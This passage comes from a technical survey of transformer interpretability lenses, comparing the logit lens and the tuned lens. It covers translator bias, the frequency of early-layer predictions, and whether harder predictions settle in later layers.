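The translator raises accuracy by six to eight points through most of the network, but under both lenses accuracy rises slowly over the first five layers and much faster after that. So in this model the late rise is not just a by-product of using the wrong coordinates, as it could well be in GPT-Neo.

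Blaine, who works in research communications at the AI company Noeon Research, argued in a forum comment that falling perplexities do not support the iterative-guess view, in which each layer improves an existing prediction. Any layered network computes features that are more useful from one layer to the next. An image classifier may go from lines to curves to circles to faces, and a separate decoder for each layer would get steadily better at naming the image even if no early layer contained a guess about it. A single lens that worked at every layer would be better evidence, because it would require a consistent format for the prediction. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) uses the same methods to elicit layer-by-layer predictions from recurrent language models. This shows that such predictions don't depend on attention, but it does not answer Blaine's objection.

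Belrose and colleagues had run something close to Blaine's test on Pythia 12B by using each layer's translator on every other layer. Their transfer penalty is the extra loss when a translator trained on one layer decodes another layer's states. The penalty was small between nearby layers and grew as the layers' covariance matrices became less alike, with a rank correlation of −0.78 between penalty and similarity. It was larger when a translator trained on a layer with the rogue dimensions was used on a layer without them than in the reverse case, possibly because the translator had learned to depend on those dimensions. Blaine read these results as suggestive but not compelling, which seems right, because they are consistent with slow drift in the prediction's format but also with slow drift in other features.

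### Does the model use the same directions as the lens?

A decoder can predict a model's output from features that the model itself never uses. Belrose and colleagues therefore tested whether directions in the residual stream that matter to the tuned lens also matter to the model. They erase a direction v by setting the state's component along v to its average value over a dataset:

erased h = h + P_v( h̄ − h )

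Here h̄ is the average state and P_v keeps only the part of a vector that lies along v. Setting the component to zero would be cruder, because if the component is always large, later layers may depend on it as a constant. Removing it would then do damage even though it carries no information about the text.

The influence of v on a function f (the lens or the rest of the model) is the average divergence that the erasure causes:

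σ(v; f) = average of D( f(h) ‖ f(erased h) )

Their search, called causal basis extraction, finds the direction with the greatest influence on the tuned lens's output, then repeatedly finds the most influential direction at right angles to all the previous ones. It resembles principal component analysis but ranks directions by influence instead of variance. They then erased each direction from the model's own state, ran the remaining layers and measured how much the model's output changed.

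At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the tuned lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction strongly affected the lens while barely affecting the model. This is good evidence that the tuned lens does not rely on features that the model does not use, though the evidence is limited to the individual directions that the search found in a fairly small model.

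The converse does not hold, because even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That is a small amount, but the test may understate what the lens misses. The search ranks directions by their effect on the lens, so once it has found those that affect the lens, it has no way to single out a direction that matters only to the model. It may split such a direction among dozens of others, each with a small share of the effect. Belrose and colleagues also erased each direction at all positions at once, so the model's output at one position could also change because attention read altered states at earlier positions. The lens reads only one position, so a direction that serves only later positions would affect the model but not the lens. The test cannot separate this case from the others, which matters for the question of idle layers.

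Influence measures only how far an output moves, so Belrose and colleagues devised a test of stimulus-response alignment on Pythia 160M to measure which way it moves. At one position, they replace the state's components along a layer's ten most influential directions with those from a different, randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the decoded prediction, and the response is the change in the model's output. They express both as changes in log-probability, relative to a weighted average over tokens, and give more weight to tokens to which the model assigned higher probability. The alignment is the cosine of the angle between stimulus and response.

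Alignment ignores the size of the response. If the stimulus doubles the odds of "dog" and halves those of "cat", a response that shifts both in the same directions but only a fifth as far in log-probability still has an alignment of 1. Alignment rose towards the later layers and was somewhat higher at every layer for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. This supports the translator, although the gain is modest for a lens that decodes so much better.

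Later work gives examples of what a lens can miss. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task when researchers add them to its state but often do not decode into the task's answers. A tuned lens did not help, and on four of six models it made the readings slightly worse. However, that lens could only rescale each coordinate, not rotate the state. Since a weaker decoder has more ways to fail, its failure is more plausibly weaker evidence that the vectors are not decodable, although the paper treats it as especially strong evidence. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used a full translator in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For multi-step questions, they found other directions that, when erased, changed the output about twice as much as erasing the tuned lens's directions for the same concepts.

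Pettyjohn and colleagues found a similar mismatch in an 8-billion-parameter model. They ranked six kinds of component by how much toxic language their lenses decoded from each, and again by how much less toxic the model became when they altered each one. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.43. Six items are too few to conclude much from this correlation, but MLP outputs ranked last for decoded toxic language and first for reducing toxicity when altered.

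### Which layer made the change?

The two lenses can attribute one change in the prediction to different layers. In the two-coordinate model from the background section, the first coordinate decides between A and B, and layer 2 subtracts the second coordinate from it. Suppose now that every text starts in the state (0.5, 0), and that layer 1, depending on earlier words, adds (0, 3) in half of all texts and nothing in the rest. After layer 1, a translator can do layer 2's subtraction itself, with the matrix whose rows are (1, −1) and (0, 1). Before layer 1, nothing in the state distinguishes the two kinds of text, so the best the translator can do is the average of the two final probabilities, 0.62 and 0.08. For a text in which layer 1 adds (0, 3), the probability of A is:

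| | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| After layer 1 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| After layer 2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Layer 1 seems to do nothing under the logit lens, and layer 2 seems to do nothing under the tuned lens, but again the model needs both. After layer 1, the tuned lens correctly predicts the final output, but it misdescribes what the model has computed so far, because the model has not yet done the subtraction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also distinguishes between what a model is likely to predict and what it is computing. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens can skip intermediate steps in this way in real models.

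The tuned lens sometimes shows predictions that differ from the model's final output. Earlier researchers had applied the logit lens to prompts containing wrongly labelled examples and found that predictions from earlier layers were often more accurate than the final ones. Belrose and colleagues repeated the experiment with the tuned lens on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, for which the logit lens doesn't work. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. If the translators could only repeat the final answer, accuracy would have been at chance at every layer. But the translators are trained on ordinary text, so on these prompts their output may be closer to what the model usually predicts from a similar hidden state than to what it is about to predict.

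A sudden change under the logit lens can be a change of coordinates. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a twelve-layer model gets from "best" to "worst" when it completes a sentence about the best of times. Under the logit lens, the relevant components become readable only in the last three layers. Under the tuned lens, they are readable about six layers earlier. One MLP unit already promotes "worst" there, and a later one decodes to "opposite", but "worst" still reaches the top of the ranking only in the last layers. This suggests that the late burst of activity under the logit lens is partly earlier work being converted into a form that the unembedding can score.

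Part of that early legibility may come from the translator. Belrose and colleagues decoded vectors from the weights of a small Pythia model and from randomly shuffled weights, then scored how closely related the top tokens were in meaning. For one set of weights in the attention heads, the real vectors averaged 0.124 under the tuned lens and the random ones 0.116, compared with 0.075 and 0.070 under the logit lens. The translator raised the random vectors' score by far more than the difference between random and real vectors. A coherent list of words from an early layer is therefore weak evidence until someone has compared it with the same translator's output for random vectors.

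Comparing tuned-lens predictions before and after a layer raises a related problem, because both the state and the translator change. The transfer results suggest that decoding both states with one translator would avoid this. With A and b held fixed, the vector that goes into the final normalisation changes by exactly A F(h), the layer's own addition after translation, so any change in the decoded prediction comes from the layer. The drawback is the transfer penalty, which is low between most neighbouring layers and higher where rogue dimensions appear. An unchanged prediction would still rule out changes only in the directions to which that translator responds.

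## Common words in early layers: the model's guess or the translator's default

After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the top token under the tuned lens is usually a very common one, such as "the". Gupta and colleagues see this as the start of their Guess-then-Refine process, in which the model guesses from word statistics before it has processed much of the text, and later layers correct the guess. But the tuned lens adds a learned vector to every state it decodes, and that vector alone could produce the common words. If so, there may be no early guess to correct, and the decoded prediction could stay much the same across several early layers regardless of what those layers compute.

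### The evidence for an early guess

Gupta and colleagues counted how often each token occurs in English Wikipedia and divided the vocabulary into four groups. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text, depending on how the model splits words. The next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 make up 16–21%, and the remaining tens of thousands make up 35–40%. The researchers then cut Wikipedia paragraphs off at random points between words and gave the beginnings to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They decoded the prediction after each layer with the translators that the tuned lens's developers had published.

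In Pythia 6.9B, over 75% of the top tokens after the first layer were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent ranked first only about 10% of the time after the first layer, and roughly four times as often by the last. The final prediction differed from the first-layer top token almost 80% of the time when that token was one of the ten most frequent, and nearly always when it was outside the hundred most frequent. The other models showed similar patterns.

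Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in an early state. Few attention layers have acted on it, so it contains little context, and it has not yet reached the middle layers, whose MLPs hold most of the model's factual knowledge. Without context, the best guess for the next word is one of the most common words, and they suggest that the model learns this strategy in training.

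The logit lens shows no such pattern. Most of its early top tokens come from outside the thousand most frequent. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure on early states. A lens that picks tokens more or less at random will mostly pick rare ones, because nearly all tokens in the vocabulary are rare.

### A correction that is the same for every text

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared the two lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In layers 0 to 33, about the first third of the model, the lenses almost never agreed on the top token, even though they score tokens in nearly the same way. Each lens scores a token by how far the state points along a vector for that token. For the logit lens, this vector comes from the unembedding; for the tuned lens, it comes from the unembedding combined with the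 translator's matrix. In these layers, the two vectors for a token had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. When the researchers removed the translator's bias vector, the two decoded distributions became almost identical.

The matrix therefore had almost no effect, and the tuned lens at these layers amounted to the version with only a bias vector, LogitLens( h(l) + b_l ). Its output was still closer to the model's final output than the logit lens's was, so the improvement must have come from b_l.

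The tuned lens still uses the input in these layers, since h(l) is in the formula, so Gurnee and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that it ignores the input. The correction is the same for every text, but the decoded prediction can vary by an amount that depends on the size of b_l. If b_l is three times as long as the state and at right angles to it, the final normalisation shrinks the state's contribution to about a third, much as a rogue dimension would, and b_l mostly determines the ranking.

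A matrix close to the identity also doesn't prove that early states are empty. Belrose and colleagues start every translator at the identity and train it for only 250 steps. If Gurnee and colleagues used a similar procedure, the matrix may have stayed near the identity because changing the bias vector reduced the loss faster. Whole language models learn in a similar order. Meister, Stokowiec and colleagues (2022) note in *A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* that after only a few hundred training updates, a model has probably learned little grammar or meaning, but it already outputs words in proportion to their overall frequency.

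### What a lens outputs when it reads nothing

Neither team connects the two findings. The connection drawn here is a deduction from the tuned lens's training loss, not a published result.

Suppose a decoder gives the same distribution q at every position. Let p be the model's final distribution at a position, and p̄ the average of p over all positions. Then

average D(p‖q) = average D(p‖p̄) + D(p̄‖q)

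This follows from writing log(p/q) as log(p/p̄) + log(p̄/q) in each term of the divergence. The second part contains p only as a weight, so averaging over positions replaces p with p̄.

The choice of q affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p̄ and positive otherwise. So the best constant prediction is p̄, the model's average output, in which common words have the highest probabilities. The last term is also the bias that Belrose and colleagues measure, so this prediction has zero bias even though it contains no information about the text.

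For example, a model might have a vocabulary of "the" and four nouns, and read four equally common kinds of text. For each kind, its final prediction gives a different noun a probability of 0.6 and "the" 0.4. The average output gives "the" 0.4 and each noun 0.15. If a researcher used this average as the decoded prediction for an early layer, "the" would rank first at every position, while a noun would always rank first in the final output. The model would seem to refine an early guess, even though the decoder never used the model's state. The decoder's bias is zero, and its average divergence from the final output is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.15), or 1.2 bits.

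If a translator can extract only part of the information in the state, such as that the current token is "in", its best output is likewise an average of the model's predictions after "in", and common words will rank high. Gupta and colleagues reason that common words are the model's best guess when context is missing. That reasoning applies exactly to the translator, but it doesn't necessarily apply to the model, because b_l is part of the lens and the model never uses it.

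The model must represent word frequency somewhere, but not necessarily in its early layers. GPT-2's final normalisation ends by adding a learned constant vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 Small the score this vector adds to each token has a rank correlation of 0.78 with the token's frequency. When they removed the vector, the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies in its training text rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL it rose only from 0.14 to 0.17, so the larger model must represent most of this information elsewhere, possibly in its states.

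A constant vector can also make a lens look better than it is. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a blog post by a self-described beginner, gives an example from GPT-2 Small. At the earliest layer tested, the logit lens ranked the model's eventual top token 43rd. Without the final constant vector's contribution, the lens ranked that token 910th.

### The checks for a frequency bias

Gupta and colleagues checked whether the tuned lens itself favours common words. They averaged each token's probability over many texts and compared the averages with those for the final output. In Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens matched the final averages closely even in early layers, while the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This rules out a translator that exaggerates common words, but not one that gives the same prediction whatever the input, because the best constant prediction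 matches those averages exactly.

They also point out that the same loss trains the translator at every layer. They argue that if the loss caused a preference for common words, it should appear at every layer, but it appears only in the early ones. However, the loss also trains each translator to use whatever information it can extract from the state. In late layers the state nearly determines the final prediction, so a translator that relied on averages there would have a high loss. The preference for common words should therefore fade with depth whether it comes from the model's guess or the translator's default.

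The KL divergence gives more weight to frequent tokens, so the translator might have learned to handle only those. To test this, Gupta and colleagues trained a new tuned lens for Pythia 6.9B and reduced the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000. In the early layers, "the" was still the second most frequent top token.

The meaning of this result depends on how they made the reduction, which they describe as masking the token's contribution. They may have divided the term for "the" in each divergence by 1,000. If so, the best prediction for any state would be the usual one with the probability of "the" divided by 1,000 and everything rescaled to add up to 1. With a constant prediction, the probability of "the" would fall from about 4.5% to 0.005%. If the translator were instead decoding a real guess from the state, the probability would also fall about a thousandfold relative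 to the other tokens. In both cases, "the" should almost have vanished from the top predictions. It did not, so on this reading the training must have stopped far from its optimum.

Alternatively, they may have skipped most of the positions where "the" comes next. If the model gives "the" an average probability of 0.45 at those positions and 0.026 elsewhere, skipping nearly all of them lowers the best constant probability of "the" from 0.045 to about 0.026. That is still about the average frequency of the ten most frequent tokens, so in this case "the" should remain common under both explanations.

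The translator also has no separate setting for each token. Kobayashi and colleagues found that word frequency corresponds to a direction in GPT-2's and BERT's token vector spaces. If Pythia's vectors are similar, a bias vector that learns to raise the logits of other common words will tend to raise the logit of "the" too, even with little training on "the" itself.

Therefore, neither these checks nor the contrast with the logit lens can distinguish the two accounts. The common words may be missing from the logit lens's output because it cannot decode a guess that the state contains, or because it has no bias b_l to supply them.

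### Signs that the text still matters

In the early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the top token varies across positions. "The" is only the second most frequent top token, and about a tenth of the top tokens are rare. This variation is weak evidence that the translator extracts useful information from the state, because if b_l gives several common tokens nearly equal scores, a small and meaningless difference between states can decide which token ranks first.

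The share of early top tokens that match the final prediction is stronger evidence. For common tokens in the first layer, it is about 20%. If the first-layer token were unrelated to the text, this share could be no higher than the most frequent token's share of final predictions. That token is "the", which makes up 4–5% of ordinary text. The ten most frequent tokens make up 23–25% of the text and 33% of the final predictions, which is about 1.4 times as much. At that ratio, "the" would make up 6–7% of the final predictions, far below 20%. The early readings must therefore depend on the text to some extent, if only on the current token.

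The rare tokens look more like noise, because the final output replaces nearly all of them. If the model were guessing well, it would rank a rare word first only when the text strongly suggested it, so the final output should keep such guesses more often than most. The rare tokens may come from parts of the state that the translator has failed to convert.

Accuracy is also evidence against a constant prediction, which would always give the same token and so be right equally often after every layer. In the twelve-layer model of *Darkness Visible*, the tuned lens was right at 3.5% of positions before any layer had acted and at 9.0% after the first layer. A constant prediction could be right 3.5% of the time but is unlikely to reach 9.0%. In one of the paper's examples, "Lincoln" is already the top prediction after the first layer when the text reads "Abraham".

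The evidence best fits a mixed account in which the translator supplies a default made of common words and the state shifts it somewhat, probably based on the last word or two. If so, the 75% figure reflects the default more than it reflects anything the model has computed. But this account combines results from three quite different models, and the bias-vector result comes only from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

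### A test on one model

A direct test would compare three decoders on the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, by their average divergence from the final output:

| Decoder | What it uses |
|---|---|
| p̄ | The model's average output and nothing from the state |
| LogitLens(h + b) | The state and a bias vector trained without a matrix |
| LogitLens(A h + b) | The state and the full translator |

The full translator's improvement over p̄, in bits per token, measures how much it gains from the hidden state. If there is hardly any improvement, the common words are the translator's default. Comparing the full translator with the decoder that has only a bias vector shows how much of the gain needs the matrix.

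Deleting b from an existing translator, as Gurnee and colleagues did, would remove only part of the default, because the states also supply a constant. If h̄ is the average state, the matrix contributes A h̄ at every position. Using p̄ as the baseline avoids this problem, and the score is then the entropy of p̄ minus the average entropy of p.

Without that baseline, a divergence at an early layer is hard to interpret. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports that the tuned lens's divergence at the input of OLMo 1B is about 7.0 bits with separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and 9.2 bits with one shared matrix. Neither number shows whether the lens uses any information from the token, because a constant prediction might have an equal or lower divergence.

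The test would take little work. Translators for Pythia 6.9B are public, and *Training and evaluating lenses*, from the Tuned Lens documentation, gives one command for training a lens on a Pythia model and another for evaluating it. Counting the distinct top tokens would be even easier. The blog post on GPT-2 includes such a count, made after a heavily pruned version of the Jacobian lens (described in a later section) unexpectedly beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. Over 60 prompts, the pruned lens produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

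The same baseline would help with individual predictions. Suppose the tuned lens gives "the" a probability of 0.05 and "hospital" 0.04 at some position, while the average output gives them 0.045 and 0.0001. The top token is "the", but its probability is barely above the baseline, while "hospital" is 400 times as probable as usual. A layer that raised "hospital" from 0.0001 to 0.04 would have changed the prediction substantially without changing the top token.

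If the translator defaults to common words, some predictions can also seem to settle too early. When the model's final prediction is "the", a lens that shows "the" at every position is correct from the first layer on. The later layers then seem not to change the prediction, even if they are where the model computes it. Gupta and colleagues report that words like "the" become the top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs do, and the translator's default may account for part of that difference.

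## Whether harder predictions settle in later layers

A prediction's settling layer is the layer where the top decoded token stops changing. A settling layer of 5 for "the" and 20 for "hospital" could mean that "hospital" took more computation and that easy predictions leave the later layers with little to do. Some lens evidence supports this interpretation, but experiments that skip layers have found no sign that harder problems make more use of the late ones.

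### A measure of difficulty from image recognition

The idea that an image classifier's prediction is effectively settled after a few layers for easy images, and after more layers for difficult ones, comes from Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), who proposed it in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. To get a prediction from a layer, they found the 30 images whose internal states at that layer were most similar to the given image's, and took the most common class among them. An image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this class always matches the network's final answer.

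Belrose and colleagues carried the measure over to language models, with a lens in place of the similar images. They compared it with another sign of difficulty, how late in training the model learned an example. An example counts as learned at the earliest training step from which the model's top prediction for it stays fixed. They used 143 evenly spaced checkpoints of Pythia 12B to find that step for each question in a set of tasks, and decoded the final checkpoint to find the settling layer. The rank correlations between the two were:

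| Task | What the model must decide | Tuned lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA | How to do everyday physical tasks | 0.660 | 0.620 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 0.585 | −0.340 |
| ARC-Easy | Easier science questions | 0.577 | 0.500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 0.555 | 0.292 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder science questions | 0.547 | 0.485 |
| SciQ | Science exam questions | 0.530 | 0.505 |
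| WinoGrande | Which of two nouns fits a blank | 0.517 | 0.537 |
| LogiQA | Logic problems | 0.498 | 0.277 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | 0.409 | −0.099 |
| MNLI | Whether a text supports a claim | 0.395 | 0.435 |
| RTE | Whether one text follows from another | 0.156 | 0.347 |

Under the tuned lens, predictions settled in later layers for examples that the model learned later in training, on all 11 tasks. The logit lens gave a weaker correlation on eight of them, and on QQP it gave the opposite result. The settling layer therefore depends on the lens as well as the model.

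The correlations are moderate and may not reflect computation at all. Neither measure depends on whether the answer is right. On LogiQA, the correlation is 0.498 even though Pythia 12B answered 21.4% of the questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. That correlation can hardly reflect how much work a correct solution takes. A simpler explanation is the final margin between the options. Small changes from more training or more layers can reverse the order of two nearly tied options late, but will not dislodge an option that ends far ahead. Comparing examples with equal margins would separate this explanation from difficulty.

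Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, made a comparison of this sort with human readers. They asked whether people spend longer on words that a model resolves late, once one allows for how probable the model finds each word in the end. Across eight collections of English reading times and ten models, the settling layer did not improve predictions of reading time. A measure that uses every layer did:

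D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

Here s_i is the surprisal of the actual word (the negative logarithm of its probability) under the tuned lens after layer i, and v_i is the relative depth of that step, from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. D is the average depth at which the word's surprisal changes. D improved predictions of human reading time by only about 2% as much as final surprisal did, and the gain varied considerably between collections. Reading time tests a model's effort only indirectly, but it does not support the settling layer in particular.

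### Function words, facts and multiple-choice options

Gupta and colleagues used the tuned lens to follow a model's eventual top token through the layers. In one study, they gave each model 100,000 text beginnings for each part of speech. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank near layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. A token can lose the top rank and regain it, so it may first reach the top well before the layer where the prediction settles. The pattern was similar when they recorded the last time the token reached the top.

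Some of this gap may come from the translator's default to common words, and some from function words being easier to predict. When Riccio and Maturo compared words of similar final surprisal, function words made up a slightly larger share of the late-resolving words (a median of 55%) than of the early-resolving ones (50%). They measured the word that actually came next, not the model's top token, so the two results don't conflict directly. Together, the results suggest that function words settle early because they are usually predictable. Riccio and Maturo also note that a 2025 revision of the tuned-lens paper describes the published translators as severely undertrained. Both teams used those translators, and the same answers might appear in earlier layers with better ones.

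Gupta and colleagues tested factual recall with questions from the MQuAKE dataset, keeping only the answers that the model got right. An answer such as "New York City" can take three tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, the first token of a three-token answer reached the top rank around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. One-token answers reached it around layer 15. The researchers conclude that the first token of a long answer is the hardest to predict, and that each token makes the next one easier.

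That seems right, but "City" depended on more than 12 layers of computation. The model produced "New" after a full pass through all 32 layers, then took that word as input for the next pass, which produced "York", and it used both words to predict "City". The averages also come from different sets of prompts, 409 for the first token and 924 for the last. When the model answered with a wrong fact, long answers no longer took more layers than one-token answers, although the later tokens still tended to appear in earlier layers than the first.

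The remaining study used tasks with a fixed set of answers, including MMLU (an exam with options A to D) and film reviews that the model had to label "positive" or "negative". In Pythia 6.9B, the valid options rose to the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers then reordered them. Gupta and colleagues describe this as collecting the options and then choosing between them.

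They checked this account with activation patching, which replaces a state in one run of the model with the state from another run. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was judging a review and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering an exam question. If the vector came from an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, because the later layers could still use information from the exam question. If it came from a later layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative". This shows by which layer the state has fixed the *kind* of answer, but not when the model chooses between A and B.

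The lens estimate of this changeover is the first layer where the valid options fill the top ranks. It matched the patching results in GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, but came too late in Llama 3 8B. In that model, the decoded top ranks included "neutral", which was not an option, and sometimes a lower-case letter in place of a capital. These tokens kept the criterion from being met even after the state had fixed the kind of answer.

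### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues intervened on layers to test whether a problem's difficulty affects how much a model uses its late layers. A transformer cannot go back to an earlier layer within one pass, so a step that depends on the result of another has to happen in a later layer. Problems with more of these steps should therefore make more use of late layers.

To measure the importance of a layer, e_l, they skip it at every position up to some point in the answer. They then measure how much this changes what later layers add to the residual stream at the positions after that point. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

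d = Σ l · e_l / Σ e_l

In a three-layer model with importances of 4, 2 and 1, the score is 11/7, or about 1.6. With importances of 1, 2 and 4, it is 17/7, or about 2.4.

They computed the score for Llama 3.1 70B on MATH, a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE questions that require combining several facts, or hops. The score did not rise with the difficulty level or the number of hops. Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen 3 models gave the same result. Each level had only 20 examples, so the test could have missed a small shift.

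Tests on single prompts gave similar results. The researchers replaced the vector at one position with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to see up to which layer the model needed it. In an arithmetic question, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network, and the later steps of the calculation showed no sign of using deeper layers. Small models that the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more depth for later steps, though this rests on a few examples inspected by hand. Transformers can evidently learn to use depth this way, even if the large pretrained models don't seem to.

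### How both results can hold

The lens studies measure when an answer becomes decodable at its own position, whereas the depth score measures which layers matter to computation at later positions. Suppose that in an 80-layer model, layers 1 to 40 supply information to later positions and layers 41 to 80 only adjust the current prediction. An easy token might settle at layer 45 and a hard one at layer 75, but both would have the same depth score because layers above 40 don't count towards it. Llama 3.1 70B comes close to this pattern. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping one of its late layers changes the current prediction but has little effect on later ones.

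The depth score can also miss extra work because it is an average. If a harder problem raises the importances of three layers from 1, 2, 1 to 2, 2, 2, the first and third layers do more, but the score stays at 2.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports a spread of this kind. Its test stories describe a chain of 2 to 10 family relations and end with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", so that the answer is a single token. To see where the model uses a relation, the researchers change one word in a story, then restore the original state at one position and layer. If restoring the state at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved to other positions by that layer. If restoring it at the final position does bring the answer back, the information has arrived there. In versions of GPT-2 Large trained on this task, information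 in longer stories began to move at an earlier layer and finished arriving at a later one. The model therefore used a range of layers that was wider at both ends, which can leave an average unchanged.

One of these versions also shows directly that a prediction can use more layers without settling later. The researchers had trained it with LoRA, which here adjusted only the attention weights. Under the logit lens, its correct answers appeared at similar depths for short and long stories, even though the patching showed that it used more layers for long stories.

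Difficulty does not always delay the decoded answer, however, and it may affect the depth score. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied the logit lens to Qwen 2.5 models on everyday sentence completion, school mathematics and competition mathematics. They recorded the layer at which the divergence from the final output fell below half its maximum. For the 64-layer base model, this was layer 60 for sentence completion, 57 for school mathematics and 59 for competition mathematics, so predictions on the hardest task did not settle latest. The measure is somewhat unstable (for one small model it gave layer 1 on school mathematics, but 20 and 24 on the other tasks), yet the overall results agree with the depth score.

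A likely reason is that most of a written solution to a competition problem is ordinary wording and copied numbers, which are not hard to predict even when the problem is hard. If the prediction for one token in twenty settles ten layers later than usual, the average rises by only half a layer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* makes a similar criticism of averaging over tokens. In its tests, which use one-token answers, some of the larger models, including Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, began to answer correctly several layers earlier on short stories than on long ones. Most of the smaller models showed little difference.

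### Why the model may still be computing after the answer appears

Suppose a model classifies numbers as prime or not. By layer 5 its decoded prediction is always "yes", and layers 6 to 20 test for divisors. No divisor turns up for 97, so the prediction stays "yes" and the settling layer is 5. For 91, the test finds the divisor 7 and the prediction changes to "no" at layer 20, which is then the settling layer. The model does the same computation for both numbers, and the settling layers differ only because the early guess was right for 97.

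The film reviews may be a real example of this. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B, "positive" ranked above "negative" on average until the last layer. Predictions would then tend to settle early for positive reviews and late for negative ones, even if the model needs the same layers to judge both.

An answer can also appear and then disappear. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, the logit lens gave the right answer for up to half of the ten-relation stories at intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model. By the last layer, accuracy had fallen to 10%, often because the top prediction was now a blank line for the reader to fill in. The researchers suspect that the model was suited to a different prompt format. Whatever the cause, the late layers were still changing the prediction.

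Even removing layers can mislead if the test uses too few kinds of input. Without layers 6 to 20, the imaginary model would still correctly answer "yes" for 97, but it would also wrongly answer "yes" for 91. A researcher who tested it only on prime numbers would wrongly conclude that those layers did nothing.

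## What layers do after the top word has settled

After the top decoded token has settled, the remaining layers can still reorder the tokens below it and change each token's probability. If the top token settles at layer 20 of a 48-layer model, that doesn't show what the other 28 layers do, even to the prediction at that position.

### How a token takes first place

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "saturation event" for the step at which the top token settles. In the paper's illustration, an MLP raises "dog" from third place to first, where it stays until the last layer. The previous top token, "cow", drops to fifth, which the paper calls an "elimination event".

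To find out what causes these events, they split each MLP's addition into one part per neuron. Each neuron, a single unit inside the MLP, adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on the input. The dot product of this scaled vector with a token's unembedding vector is how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's score.

Researchers ran a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 Wikipedia examples and looked at the ten largest parts of the MLP's addition in each event. In 1,579 saturation events before the last layer, the highest of the ten scores for the winning token averaged 8.5, and the lowest averaged −4.9. For tokens that lost first place, the averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean over all ten parts was close to zero. So a token usually wins because a few neurons push it up strongly, and the token it displaces is overtaken rather than pushed down.

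In the last two layers, however, some of the largest parts sharply lower the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to a small set of neurons, some of which promote rare tokens and occur only in the upper layers. They suggest that these neurons pass the prediction on without changing its top tokens. This is a guess based on where the neurons are and when they are active, mostly for very short inputs or when the next token is easy to predict. Raising the scores of many rare tokens at once would also make the model less sure of its leading token.

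Geva and colleagues also used the most active neurons to predict when a 16-layer model's top token had settled, and stopped the computation there. This skipped 20% of the layers and still gave the full model's top token in 94.1% of cases. The test compares only the top token, so it doesn't show how the skipped layers would have changed the rest of the distribution.

### Do the runner-up words settle in order?

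*Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of settling to lower ranks. A place in the ranking settles at the layer after which its token no longer changes. In one of the paper's examples from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, "toy" holds first place from layer 44 onwards, "ball" second place from layer 45 and "ribbon" third from layer 46.

One study applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens from 100 news articles, keeping only the positions where the top-ranked token had settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top five places settled in order, from first to fifth. The researchers chose the logit lens over the tuned lens partly because the tuned lens uses translators trained to match the final output, which might hide changes among the lower-ranked tokens.

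The ordering is only a tendency. For each position, they compared every pair of places that settled before the last layer. A pair agreed if the higher place settled in an earlier layer, and disagreed otherwise, including when both settled at the same layer. Their coefficient, a strict version of Kendall's tau, is

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (agreements + disagreements)

The average was 0.187, which means that about 59% of the pairs agreed at an average position.

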